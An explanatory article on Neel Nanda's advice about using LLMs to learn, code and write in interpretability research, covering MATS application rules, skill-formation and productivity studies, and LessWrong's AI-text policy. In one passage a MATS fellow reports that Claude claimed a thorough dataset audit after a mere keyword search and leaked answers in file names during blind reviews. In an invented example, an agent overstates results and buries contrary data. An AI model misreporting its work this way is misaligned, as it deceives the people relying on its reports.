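# Neel Nanda's advice on LLMs in research: use them to code and learn, but do not let them write for you

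## What Nanda allows and what he rejects

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of AI models to explain what they do. He also mentors newcomers to the field, and in 2025 he advised them on using large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. He wants them to use LLMs heavily for learning and coding. He lets them use LLMs for writing too, but he rejects applications that read like "LLM slop", meaning text that seems machine-written and careless.

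Nanda was 26 when 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, interviewed him for its podcast in July 2025. He had an undergraduate degree but no PhD, and had worked in the field for about four years, partly at Anthropic. He had joined DeepMind expecting to do his own research, but took over the team a few months later when its lead stepped down. He had mentored about 50 people, seven of whom were working at frontier AI companies. He told the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that he had hardly used LLMs day to day until a few months earlier, when he set out to become a "power user".

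Nanda does most of his mentoring through MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. MATS planned its largest programme to date for summer 2026, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, mostly in Berkeley and the rest in London. Fellows work full time on a research project and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. Applicants first choose a track, a broad area such as Policy & Governance, and then apply to streams within it. Each stream is run by one mentor or group, who may set their own application tasks. MATS compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors. It reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security.

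Nanda had worked with about 60 MATS scholars by the summer 2026 programme. In a comment quoted in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant's account of an earlier cohort, he explained that he relies heavily on a work task to select scholars and does not interview them. *MATS fellow selection*, a statistical analysis of several cohorts, excludes his stream from its comparisons between streams because his process runs parallel to the main one. The lack of an interview matters a lot for applicants because nobody will ask them to clarify a muddled paragraph.

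### The task in summer 2025

For the round due on 29 August 2025, Nanda asked applicants to pick a problem in mechanistic interpretability, work on it for about 12 hours (20 at most), and send him a write-up of what they had learned. The write-up began with an executive summary, for which he allowed up to two more hours. General study beforehand did not count towards the limit. Applicants could also submit interpretability work they had already done, but Nanda held it to a higher standard.

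The best 32 or so went on to a paid five-week exploration phase, held online from 29 September to 31 October. They spent the last two weeks in pairs on a full-time research sprint, and their performance in it largely decided who advanced. About eight people went on to a 12-week research phase in Berkeley from January to March 2026, where each pair wrote a paper with an hour and a half of Nanda's time a week.

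Nanda admitted that this was a lot of work to ask for, but said a work task lets him find promising people who look unremarkable on paper. He noted that five of his eight scholars in an earlier cohort had arrived with little experience of the field. He wrote that his ideal application teaches him something new. In practice, that means a hypothesis about a model, evidence for and against it, and a clear account of both.

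### The rule, and the advice that followed it

On the same application page, Nanda allowed applicants to use LLMs and strongly recommended it, since he considers them a crucial research tool and especially useful to people entering a new field. Applicants could use them for "coding, writing, etc, whatever you want", but were responsible for the quality of both their code and their writing. He warned, "Docs that read like LLM slop will be rejected."

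The middle part, about responsibility, matters most. It means that researchers can't excuse a bug or a false sentence by saying "the model wrote that bit". In the July interview Nanda suggested treating LLMs like "a bunch of not-very-competent interns". The comparison applies here too, because a manager who forwards an intern's report unread is still responsible for what is in it.

The penalty depends on how a document reads. Nanda set no maximum share of AI text and named no detection software. The threshold is his own judgment as a reader, so applicants have to guess a little about where it lies. Someone who typed every word by hand could fail if the prose was padded and evasive in the way people associate with chatbots, while someone whose LLM drafted half the document could pass.

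Nanda was blunter in a long guide for people who want to enter the field, dated 2 September 2025, four days after the deadline. He says of LLMs, "don't just have them write the damn thing for you." He still calls them a really helpful writing tool and recommends them above all for feedback, particularly to people who have never written in the style of a machine learning paper. He reminds readers to use an anti-sycophancy prompt, which is worded to avoid inviting flattery. A writer who is stuck can also have an LLM brainstorm, or produce a first draft for inspiration.

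Nanda's application page permits any kind of LLM use for writing, while his guide tells people not to hand the writing over to an LLM. These positions are compatible because the page sets a condition of entry and the guide gives advice on how to do the work well. An applicant who had an LLM write everything, and whose document Nanda took for careful work, would have ignored his advice without breaking his rule, though Nanda evidently thinks this seldom succeeds.

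The guide's advice on building a paper also suggests why having an LLM write the whole thing goes wrong even when the prose is smooth. Nanda wants authors to decide on one to three claims, the evidence for each, and why a reader should care, all before they write any prose. If an applicant gives an LLM a folder of results and asks for a write-up, the LLM will make those choices instead. The applicant then submits the LLM's account of what the project found, when choosing what matters is a large part of what Nanda is trying to assess.

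Nanda judges the finished text and holds the applicant responsible for it, whatever tools they used. "Write in your own words" would be the wrong summary of his advice. That rule would forbid the LLM first draft he suggests for writer's block and his own habit of dictating posts for an LLM to tidy up. It would also allow a careless document as long as a human had typed it.

### Three invented applicants

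The people, results and verdicts in this section are fictional, though the verdicts apply Nanda's published wording. All three applicants train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a concept from a model's internal activity, to detect whether the model is processing a false statement. The probe is right 91% of the time on statements about geography, the topic it trained on, but only 58% of the time on statements about medicine, where guessing would give 50%. The sensible conclusion is that the probe mostly learned something about geography.

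Marta uses LLMs in ways Nanda accepts. An LLM writes nearly all her code. She reads it, notices that some test statements also appear in the training data, and fixes that before she trusts any number. She then asks for a first draft of the write-up, dislikes most of it, and keeps the section order and two paragraphs that say what she means. She writes the executive summary herself and opens it with the fall from 91% to 58%. Under Nanda's rule, the two machine-drafted paragraphs do not count against her, and whether she gets a place now depends on her research.

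Tom's application is a borderline case. His experiment is just as good and his summary is clear, but he runs out of time and has an LLM turn his notes into the remaining five pages. The numbers are correct, but the pages repeat each result several times, describe the drop on medicine as "a nuanced picture", and end with a paragraph on implications for AI safety that Tom would struggle to defend. A reader who stops after the summary sees a decent application, but one who reads on may well call it slop. Nanda has published nothing that settles the case, though Tom could fix the pages in twenty minutes, mostly by cutting text.

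Ines gets rejected after having an AI agent run the experiment and write it up, then skimming the result. The agent claims "robust evidence" that the model represents truth and leads with 91%, but puts the 58% in a table near the end, without comment. She would have been rejected even with better prose, because her main claim fails on her own data and she is responsible for it. Nanda writes in the September 2025 guide that he often thinks well of people who publish nuanced negative results, and poorly of people who pretend their results are better than they are.

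### His reasons

Nanda lets applicants use LLMs because he wants to gauge how well they will do as researchers, which "includes whatever tools you'd actually use". He also describes the application task as a fairly realistic simulation of research. Scholars in the stream will use an LLM on most working days, so a test without one would not reflect their work. In the July 2025 interview, he went further and said that anyone trying to get into a field without LLMs is making a mistake.

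One fair objection is that a good write-up is weaker evidence about the applicant if an LLM can do much of the task. Nanda does not address this on the application page, but his selection process partly answers it. The write-up only gets someone into the exploration phase, so the final choice does not rest on it alone. Participants then do two weeks of full-time research with a partner, where anyone who cannot explain their own experiment will probably struggle to hide it.

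He also cares about communication for its own sake. Clear writing comes first in his list of what he values in an application, ahead of good taste in problems and technical skill, and he told applicants in August 2025 not to rush the write-up. In the guide, he argues that research nobody understands does not matter, and that readers will remember only a few sentences of any paper. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he similarly advises people writing cold emails to assume that the reader is busy and may stop at any point. If an LLM stretches four findings over six pages, such a reader is more likely to stop before reaching the good one.

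Nanda also says in the guide that it is often quite easy to recognize LLM-written slop. This is a useful warning to applicants, because he will be judging them and bad LLM text will probably hurt their chances. It is weaker evidence that LLM text is easy to detect in general, since readers can't count the LLM text they failed to notice.

Nanda does not call AI prose a sign of low effort when he sets out the rule on the application page or in the guide's advice on writing, though people often assume this is a further reason for the rule. He comes closest in a later comment on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion about labels for AI-written text. He said that he does not want to read most kinds of slop, and that he could imagine coming to associate the label with "skip, not worth my time". His complaint is about wasting the reader's time. Low effort by the writer may well lie behind it, but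 he did not say so.

### Later rounds

The wording above dates from August and September 2025, and Nanda has recruited since. Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, announced the next round for MATS on 24 November 2025, with a deadline of 23 December. It had the same structure, with about 32 people in a five-week online phase, this time from 2 February to 6 March 2026, and about eight in the research phase from June to August. Ha explained that the stream opens earlier than the others to make room for the online training phase. The announcement contains nothing about LLMs, so it is unclear whether Nanda kept his August wording for that round.

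Applications for the summer 2027 programme open on 17 December 2026, and MATS's description of how to apply does not mention a separate process for Nanda's stream. Applicants should follow the form rather than the permission Nanda gave in August 2025, because MATS's *Autumn 2026* page bans LLM-written applications unless a form or work test explicitly allows them.

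## Learning and coding with LLMs

Nanda told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that LLMs are quite bad at expert-level work but pretty good at junior-level work, and that junior people aren't perfectly reliable either. A newcomer starts below junior level, so even a model that makes some mistakes can teach them a lot.

### Studying a paper

In his September 2025 guide, Nanda suggests that learners start by putting the paper itself in the LLM's context, which is the text available to it as it answers. For a software library, they would put in the source code. He advises this because the model's memory of either may be poor. The learner then asks for a summary and keeps asking questions. He recommends that newcomers skim most papers this way and read a few in full with the chat open.

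He also likes to compare answers. AI Studio, a Google website for using its Gemini models, can show two responses to the same question side by side. For more important questions, he asks several companies' models, then has one of them assess all the answers and merge them. He thinks a point that appears independently in two answers is probably not a hallucination (an invented fact). That seems right for random inventions, but less so for popular misconceptions, which two models could learn from the same web pages. He also suggests asking for supporting quotes and checking that they are real, though he admits he often doesn't bother.

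The last step is to explain the material back to the LLM. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people are often too passive when they ask for a summary, read it, and can't tell whether they have understood. He wants them to describe the technique in their own words, ask what they got wrong, and repeat until nothing needs correcting.

Suppose a learner is studying activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal activity from one run into another to see whether the output changes. She writes that it "finds where the model stores a fact". An LLM with a good review article in its context should point out that the experiment only shows that the copied activity affects the answer on the prompts tested. She then revises her explanation and tries again. Nanda also expects learners to be able to code the core techniques themselves on a small model, which is harder to fake than a written explanation.

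### The anti-sycophancy prompt

Explaining an idea back to an LLM doesn't help if the LLM praises a wrong explanation, and LLMs tend to go easy on the user. Nanda suggests pretending that someone else wrote the text. One of his example prompts begins, "I saw someone claiming this, but it seems pretty dumb to me." In another, the user tells the LLM that a friend wants brutally honest feedback and will be offended by anything less.

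With this prompt, the model still tends to please the user. It would do that by praising an explanation the user wrote, but if the user is annoyed by a stranger's explanation, pleasing them means finding its faults.

This also means the criticism is biased. Nanda acknowledged in the interview that the model might find too many flaws, but called this the right problem to have. That is probably true for an expert, but a beginner may not be able to tell a false correction from a true one, and could abandon a correct explanation. One way to test for this bias is to submit a paragraph from a trusted textbook with the same prompt and count the "errors" the model reports. It also helps to ask the model for the passage in the paper that each criticism is based on.

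Nanda also offers milder versions of "I hate this guy", such as a friend's request for honesty or, milder still, a request for help with a sensitive reply. He warned that the harsh version can sting. Feedback on one of his own blog posts included sections called "Slight Smugness" and "Air of Arrogance".

### Coding, and his own habits

Nanda thinks LLMs belong at the core of a researcher's coding workflow. As evidence, he says his MATS scholars of early 2025 were strikingly better than those of six months before, and he credits a good part of the improvement to better LLMs. This is his impression, as he had no group of scholars working without LLMs for comparison. The applicants may also have been stronger, or Nanda may have become a better mentor.

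His advice on how much to delegate depends on what the code is for:

- **Code written to learn from.** The learner writes it, and the LLM acts only as a tutor. In coding tutorials he tells people to use a chatbot in the browser and not to copy and paste its code.
- **Throwaway code.** A command-line agent, which writes and runs programs from plain instructions, can do the whole job. If the draft is full of bugs, the researcher should read it properly or start again.
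- **Code that a result depends on.** The researcher should work in an editor that makes the LLM's changes easy to read. If an LLM largely wrote a key experiment, Nanda recommends reimplementing it by hand before writing up the results.

Nanda can use LLMs heavily because he has made good prompts easy to produce. He dictates a rambling description of the task, including the failures he wants to avoid, and has an LLM turn it into a prompt. He saves the long prompts as text snippets, so that typing ">debug prompt" pastes in a full set of debugging instructions. He prepared for the interview by dictating for several hours. Because the models change quickly, he advises anyone who hasn't tried an LLM in the last six months, or has never tried one for a particular purpose, to try it once and see what happens.

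### Worked example: the happiness vector

One exercise in the guide shows how the work can be divided. The learner builds a steering vector for happiness, a list of numbers that pushes a model's output toward happiness when added to its internal activity. The model can be GPT-2 Small, an old language model that runs on almost any computer.

An LLM first writes 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones. The learner runs them through GPT-2 and records the activations, the numbers inside the model, at a middle layer. The vector is then:

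v = average activation on happy prompts − average activation on sad prompts

If each activation had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 3) for happy prompts and (1, 3) for sad ones, v would be (4, 0). The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share, such as being in English. While GPT-2 generates new text, the learner adds v to the activations at that layer, usually after multiplying it by some strength. An LLM then rates how happy the responses seem, and the score should be higher than it was without v.

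| Step | What the LLM can do | What the learner must be able to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Write the prompts | Write all 64 | How the two sets differ apart from mood |
| Record activations | Write the code | Which layer and which words the code reads |
| Subtract the averages | Write the code | What cancels out and what remains |
| Steer the model | Write the code | What happens if the strength is too high |
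| Rate the responses | Score every one | What the scores are without steering |

The result can go wrong in the right-hand column. If the happy prompts are also full of exclamation marks, the vector will partly encode punctuation. If the strength is too high, GPT-2 may just repeat "happy", and a careless rater could score that well. A learner who has thought about this will read the responses, try a random vector of the same length, and subtract v to see whether the text gets sadder. These checks are quick, but they go beyond Nanda's instructions, which end once the score rises.

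There is particular reason to doubt the first row. A fellow in a different MATS stream from January to March 2026 found Claude very bad at getting another LLM to produce good datasets and at checking them. Claude would search for a few likely words, then report that it had done a thorough audit. When the fellow asked for a blind review, in which a second agent had to guess what behaviour a dataset showed, Claude often left the answer in the file name, as in "examples-of-sycophancy.jsonl".

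This is one person's experience, and the fellow didn't try the same tasks on other companies' models. The remedy the fellow describes is easy, though. Claude can write a small script that displays the data clearly enough for a person to read, and with 64 prompts there is no excuse for skipping this.

### Do people learn less with an LLM?

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this on 52 developers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two Trio tasks. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

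The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone.

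They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked:

| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then delegated | 4 | 35% | 22 |
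| Had the AI repeatedly debug or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. This is weak evidence that asking for explanations removes the harm, because participants chose their own approach and those who asked may have been more eager to learn. The groups were also tiny, and the quiz came straight after the task.

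Other trials had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised scores on later unaided tests by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain lasted a week, and it went mainly to people who used the assistant to explain concepts. The review also covers a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved immediate performance but lowered unaided performance afterwards. The decline was mostly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. Both comparisons of usage styles have the same weakness as Shen and Tamkin's.

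Explaining back probably answers part of the worry about shallow learning, though none of these experiments tested it. Nanda has the person explain things to the AI, which takes more effort and should expose more gaps than having the AI explain things to the person, as it did in the successful groups. But the worst group in the table also submitted its own work for checking, and it seems not to have tried to understand the corrections. A learner who pastes in an explanation, accepts the LLM's fixes and moves on could end up in the same position.

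Explaining back is also unlikely to teach debugging, where the gap was largest. Nanda's rule that learners should first write the code themselves helps more with debugging, because it makes them encounter the errors.

### Does it make coding faster?

The evidence on speed is more mixed than Nanda's confidence suggests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites randomised trials in which developers finished tasks 21–56% faster with AI, and one in which experienced developers were 19% slower. METR, which measures AI capabilities, ran the trial with the slower developers in early 2025. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average, mostly using Cursor, the editor Nanda later recommended. His scholars usually write small, new programs in a field they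 barely know, so the slowdown may not apply to them.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, which Becker, Rush and colleagues describe in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more), and both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

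These figures are probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. METR (2026) thinks AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. It also warns that developers' estimates of their own speedup can be quite unreliable, so there is reason to be careful with Nanda's impression of his scholars too.

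Some newer evidence supports his narrower claim that better models make better researchers. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, people had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. Those using the newer Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That is a large difference, but speed on a single task is weak evidence that someone has become a better scientist.

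Faster coding may not lead to more finished research. In Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), 400 social scientists chosen at random received access to Claude Code, its coding agent. In the next six months, they began 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers. Six months is a short time for a paper, so that could change. In software companies, checking the code causes the delay. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that coding agents raised productivity, but reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. A researcher working alone has to do all the reviewing.

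### What has replaced his 2025 tools

Nanda expected his tool recommendations to go out of date fast, and they have. In September 2025 he suggested paying for a good model and named Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 Thinking. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, as reported by Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

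He preferred Cursor for coding and called Claude Code tempting but bad for learning. Many developers have since moved to command-line agents like Claude Code. METR saw their use grow throughout 2025, and *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) studies Microsoft's early 2026 rollout of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI.

Nanda's objection to coding agents may have held up better than his recommendation of Cursor. He liked Cursor because it made the AI's code easier to read, whereas agents make it easier to skip reading it. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than the chat assistant in their study did, since people no longer have to think through each question. The newest models still need supervision. Hong tested six of them on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

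## Writing with an LLM's help and still answering for the text

Nanda's advice to settle the claims and evidence before writing any prose comes from a longer method in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, which he wrote in May 2025 after supervising more than 20 papers. His September 2025 guide, *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, gives a shorter version. He also says he has often properly understood an idea only after writing it up, which is a reason not to hand over the writing even to a very good LLM.

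### The order of work

Nanda's method is to compress the project as far as possible and then expand it in stages. The invented truth probe from earlier, which was right 91% of the time on geography and 58% on medicine, can serve as an example.

The author first reduces the work to one to three claims. Nanda suggests describing it aloud to someone and asking them to repeat it back, planning a talk, or giving an LLM the research notes and asking for the key points. The author then checks for anything missing, unnecessary or misleading. An LLM can find candidate claims, but the author has to decide how strong each one should be. "We found a topic on which a truth probe fails" needs one trustworthy example, while "truth probes generally fail on new topics" needs many topics and probably several models. An LLM working only from the notes can't account for the author's private doubts about the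 medicine test.

The author next sets out the evidence, ideally one to three key experiments per claim, and the reason a reader should care. Nanda wants authors to ask whether the claim could be false even if the evidence is true. For example, the probe may have failed on the medical statements because they were longer. An LLM with an anti-sycophancy prompt can produce a dozen such explanations, and the author decides which are worth testing. Nanda also recommends LLMs for a quick literature review, though he thinks reading the papers is much better if there is time. The author has to get the review right because the same result can look modest or arrogant depending on what they present as new.

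The next step is to write the condensed summary, which in a paper is the abstract. Nanda's usual pattern starts with an uncontroversial sentence that introduces the topic, then states the problem, the main contribution and the key evidence, preferably with a number, and ends with why it matters. An LLM can shorten a draft or point out jargon. The author decides which details to cut, and in this case must keep the 58% figure.

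The author then writes a bullet-point outline and asks what would go wrong if each part were left out. An LLM can spot claims in the outline that have no evidence under them. This is also a good time to ask a mentor for comments, because Nanda finds it much faster to comment on an outline than on eight pages of dense prose.

The introduction and figures come before the rest of the prose. Nanda suggests, only half joking, that authors spend about equal time on the abstract, the introduction, the figures, and everything else combined, because many readers stop early. An LLM can write the plotting code once the author has decided what the plot should show. Here, two bars and a line at 50% to mark random guessing would be enough.

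The author writes the full text only after that. An author with writer's block can then try Nanda's suggestion of having an LLM write a draft from the outline and some relevant papers, but shouldn't copy the result into the paper. He finds that LLMs sometimes produce good ideas, and that annoyance at a bad draft can get a writer writing again. A bad draft also does less harm at this stage, since the author can compare it with an outline they already trust.

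Nanda doesn't claim to follow all of this himself, especially in blog posts. He finds academic papers frustrating to write and much prefers blogging, where he often uses a quicker process.

### Dictating a draft

He described his method in a 2026 comment on the forum LessWrong. He talks through a complete rough draft and gives Gemini the recording, with samples of his past writing and instructions to keep his voice as far as possible. He then revises the result until he is happy with it, which he says usually takes only light editing. While dictating he rewords things, changes his mind, adds to earlier sections and leaves himself reminders, and he finds an LLM helpful for sorting this out.

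By then he had worked this way for about a year. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, from April 2025, he thanked "my co-author Gemini 2.5 Pro" and said he had given it a long voice memo and 200,000 tokens of old blog posts (very roughly 150,000 words). That July he told 80,000 Hours that Gemini was the only mainstream model he knew of that handled audio well, and that it could process an hour of dictation. Some of his saved prompts have the model criticise and redraft its first answer, so he only has to read the second.

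Nanda chooses the claims, examples and reasons before he gives Gemini the recording, so this is very different from asking a chatbot for a post on some topic. He says that most of the wording is also his, and that he would cut anything the model added if he considered it false testimony. Testimony here means text that a named person vouches for as a report of what they think, saw or felt.

In the same comment, he listed four posts he had written with substantial LLM help. One is the guide in which he tells newcomers not to leave the writing to an LLM. He had edited some of the posts lightly and others heavily.

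### The rules he was responding to

LessWrong's 2025 policy let established users write with AI help if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. As a rough guide, the moderators asked for at least one minute of work per 50 words. Authors also had to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and avoid the stereotypical style of an AI assistant. First-time writers could not submit any AI text.

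The moderators later admitted that the clause about style had amounted to a ban on LLM writing. They had enforced it fairly consistently against new users and very inconsistently against everyone else. In March 2026, LessWrong replaced it with a rule about where the text came from:

| Must go in a marked LLM block | Can stay outside |
|---|---|
| Text that an LLM wrote | Text that a person wrote and an LLM lightly edited |
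| Text that an LLM wrote and a person then edited | Text that a person wrote using facts, arguments or examples found with an LLM |
| Text that a person wrote and an LLM substantially edited | Code |

A block shows the model's name and sets the text in a different font. The moderators also began automatically rejecting established users' posts that scored too high on the forum's AI detector. They already did this with new users' posts, and they planned to lower the threshold.

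Oliver Habryka, who runs the site with the other administrators, counts changing a few scattered sentences as light editing, and rewriting several in a row or adding paragraphs as heavy editing. He does not object to an LLM suggesting that a section be moved. The moderators also like authors to get comments from an LLM and make the changes by hand. Authors have to mark a whole phrase copied from a chat, but they can use a term they picked up there without marking it.

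Counting sentences is only a rough guide, because one small edit can change a claim. Suppose an author writes "The probe fails on medicine" and an LLM changes it to "The probe may be somewhat less reliable in medical contexts." The edit affects only one sentence, but it hides the main result. The moderators gave this kind of change as a reason to distrust LLM editing in general. They think authors often miss the added qualifiers and swapped words because people tend not to read typical LLM prose closely.

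### Why text might need a person behind it

The new policy draws on Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), which addresses why a reader might care whether someone wrote a paragraph or generated it with an LLM, even if the words are the same.

Benson-Tilsen answers that people read to learn what someone thinks and often keep dealing with that person. Readers can ask for an example, watch the author's view change, and trust the author more or less next time depending on how the claim turned out. They can't do this when someone posts generated text as their own, because the person they would question never had the thoughts in it.

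Nanda says people shouldn't post LLM text that contains something surprising they haven't checked, because they don't know whether it is true. If they have checked it thoroughly, he thinks they could write something better themselves. If nothing in it is surprising, he sees little reason to post it.

The second of these claims is the weakest, since a researcher can check every number and still write badly, perhaps because they are working in a second language. Benson-Tilsen would rather read the clumsy version because he may be able to work out what the person meant. That suits a reader who can ask follow-up questions, but Nanda doesn't ask any when he picks applicants from their write-ups.

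Benson-Tilsen accepts that his objection weakens the more an author changes the text. He also urges people who have investigated something to write down the most interesting parts as a stream of consciousness, which is similar to Nanda's practice of dictating. His argument is therefore strong against a write-up that an LLM produced from a folder of results, but much weaker against a tidied dictation.

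The forum's rule doesn't depend on Benson-Tilsen's claim that current LLMs have no mind behind their words, which many people would dispute. According to the policy announcement, it is enough to justify the rule that someone other than the named author produced the text. The announcement compares this to plagiarism, which steals credit and also misleads readers about what the author believes. Another moderator cares less about false "I" statements than about the implied promise that each sentence is worth reading.

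Research write-ups contain testimony that readers usually can't check, such as "We read 50 outputs by hand" or "we chose the layer before looking at the test results". An LLM drafting a methods section could easily add such a sentence, true or not, because papers are full of them, and a tired author could leave it in.

Nanda also wants researchers to share more of the knowledge they usually leave out of papers, such as an idea they misunderstood for months or a hunch they can't fully defend. He suggests putting it in an appendix or a blog post. An LLM can tidy up what the author writes about these things, but it would have to invent anything the author never mentioned.

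### The argument over Nanda's posts

Nanda asked on LessWrong whether he would have to put whole posts in a labeled block, since his method looked a lot like an LLM writing text and a person editing it. He objected that the rule gave the same label to posts involving very different amounts of human work. He said he would read the label as "this is LLM slop which you should ignore", and that if the rule had applied to his earlier posts, he would have broken it or published them on a personal blog. He preferred a tag with several options for how much an LLM had contributed.

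The reply was that such a tag would achieve almost none of the policy's goals. Posts on the forum often include sentences like "I was surprised by X". If an LLM made some of these up, readers can't tell which are real, even if they know the post is 50% AI.

Nanda then suggested a different standard, that authors stand by a piece as much as if they had written it themselves. A moderator agreed that this was roughly the real standard, but had been surprised by how badly people judge whether they meet it. Users with high karma, the forum's score for well-received contributions, misjudged this less often than new users, but still too often. The moderator offered to check heavily edited posts before publication and let some authors skip the blocks, but admitted this would be a bit inconvenient.

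Similarly, EA Forum (2026) reports that when its moderators asked authors to disclose AI use, some low-effort generated posts opened with a claim that the author had substantially edited the text and endorsed it.

This is good evidence that some authors misjudge or misreport their own work, but neither forum gave figures. Moderators also see many bad submissions and are less likely to notice the LLM-assisted posts that work well. For example, Nanda's four posts were popular, and the moderators seem to have learned how he made them only when he told them.

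The moderators found no problem with the four posts, which all scored 0.0 on the forum's detector. Habryka said he hadn't thought of dictation when considering the policy, and that a dictated post needs no block if it is only lightly edited after transcription. Nanda asked the moderators to reword the policy because the published categories seemed to cover his posts. He said he would be reasonably happy with "text written or dictated by a human".

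The detector score suggests that Gemini kept Nanda's style, but it can't show that he believes every sentence. The moderators largely had to take his word for that, although they had just explained why they dislike doing so. His record makes this reasonable. Benson-Tilsen wants readers to trust people according to how their past claims turned out, and Nanda has published many claims. Moderators will probably be more suspicious of newcomers who copy his method.

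### A user who changed their mind

Another user in the thread worked in nearly the same way. They dictated their posts, gave Claude the transcript with some of their past writing, and edited what came back. Two-thirds of the way through a long series, they were happy with it and hadn't noticed any typical LLM phrases, or any points that Claude had added or left out against their wishes.

They later corrected this. On rereading, they had found the drafts "basically useless" and were rewriting everything by hand. The drafts still helped as an outline, but almost every sentence needed replacing.

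Someone asked the user how they could have written so much before noticing. The user explained that the drafts would have been a reasonable introduction for themselves three months earlier, but the posts were for people who knew far less. They thought this was mostly not Claude's fault, because they had never dictated the careful explanation those readers needed and tidying could not add it.

These drafts might well have satisfied the moderators, since as far as the user could tell, they made the user's own points in the user's own style. They failed because of what Nanda calls the illusion of transparency, where an author who has spent months on a project forgets how little the reader knows about it. Dictation may make this worse, because no listener is there to look confused. Nanda's own dictation may need less repair because he has spent years explaining his field to newcomers, but two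 people's experiences are too few to tell.

Authors struggle to catch this problem by rereading because they fill the gaps from memory without noticing. A better check is to give the opening to someone outside the project and ask them what it claims. Nanda recommends swapping papers with another author who also needs a reader.

If nobody is available to read the draft, the author can paste it into a new chat, without the notes, and ask the LLM to state the main claim and list every term whose meaning it had to guess. This test is easier to pass than a reading by a human newcomer, because the LLM can already explain terms like "linear probe" that a newcomer may not have met. The draft needs work if the LLM can't find the claim, but a person might still be lost even when the LLM finds it.

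### A test for one paragraph

An author can ask these questions about any paragraph, including one they typed themselves:

1. What would go wrong if I cut it?
2. If a reader asked why I was so confident, could I answer without going back to the LLM?
3. Did everything it reports me doing, noticing or feeling really happen?
4. Is it exactly as confident as I am, with no qualifiers that crept in during editing?
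5. Could someone who has never seen the project say what it claims after reading it once?

Suppose an LLM's draft about the probe contains this paragraph: "Surprisingly, accuracy was somewhat lower on medical statements. We carefully examined these cases and found a nuanced relationship between topic and truth."

The result is worth keeping, so the paragraph passes the first question, but it fails the others. The author had expected the drop and had looked at only four of the errors. "Somewhat lower" understates a fall from 91% to 58%, and not even the author could explain the nuanced relationship. An honest version would be: "Accuracy fell from 91% on geography to 58% on medicine, where guessing would give 50%. We read four of the errors and saw no pattern." The LLM could have written the first sentence from the results table, but it could have written the second only if the author had told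 it about the four errors.

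## Choosing a rule for AI-written text, and checking it

Nanda can judge applicants by their write-ups partly because he later watches the best of them do research. Many selectors have more text to read and no such second look. In summer 2026, 2,203 people applied to MATS and 126 received offers, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* Someone in that position, or someone who edits a forum or a conference, has roughly four rules to choose from:

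| Rule | Example | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Judge quality only | Nanda, 2025 | Time to read closely, and a later test that doesn't depend on prose |
| Allow LLMs with disclosure | EA Forum, May to July 2026 | Authors who describe their own LLM use accurately |
| Ban LLM text and monitor | MATS, autumn 2026 | A detector that rarely flags human text, and a clear definition of "write" |
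| Label text automatically | EA Forum since July 2026 | The same kind of detector, and readers who are free to skip a post |

### Judging quality alone

This rule works without a detector or any admission of LLM use, and it doesn't penalize applicants who had an LLM correct their English. It is almost enough for an editor, who mainly wants a clear and correct article. It is less useful for someone choosing between applicants, who wants to know how a person will work next year and may be reading an LLM's work.

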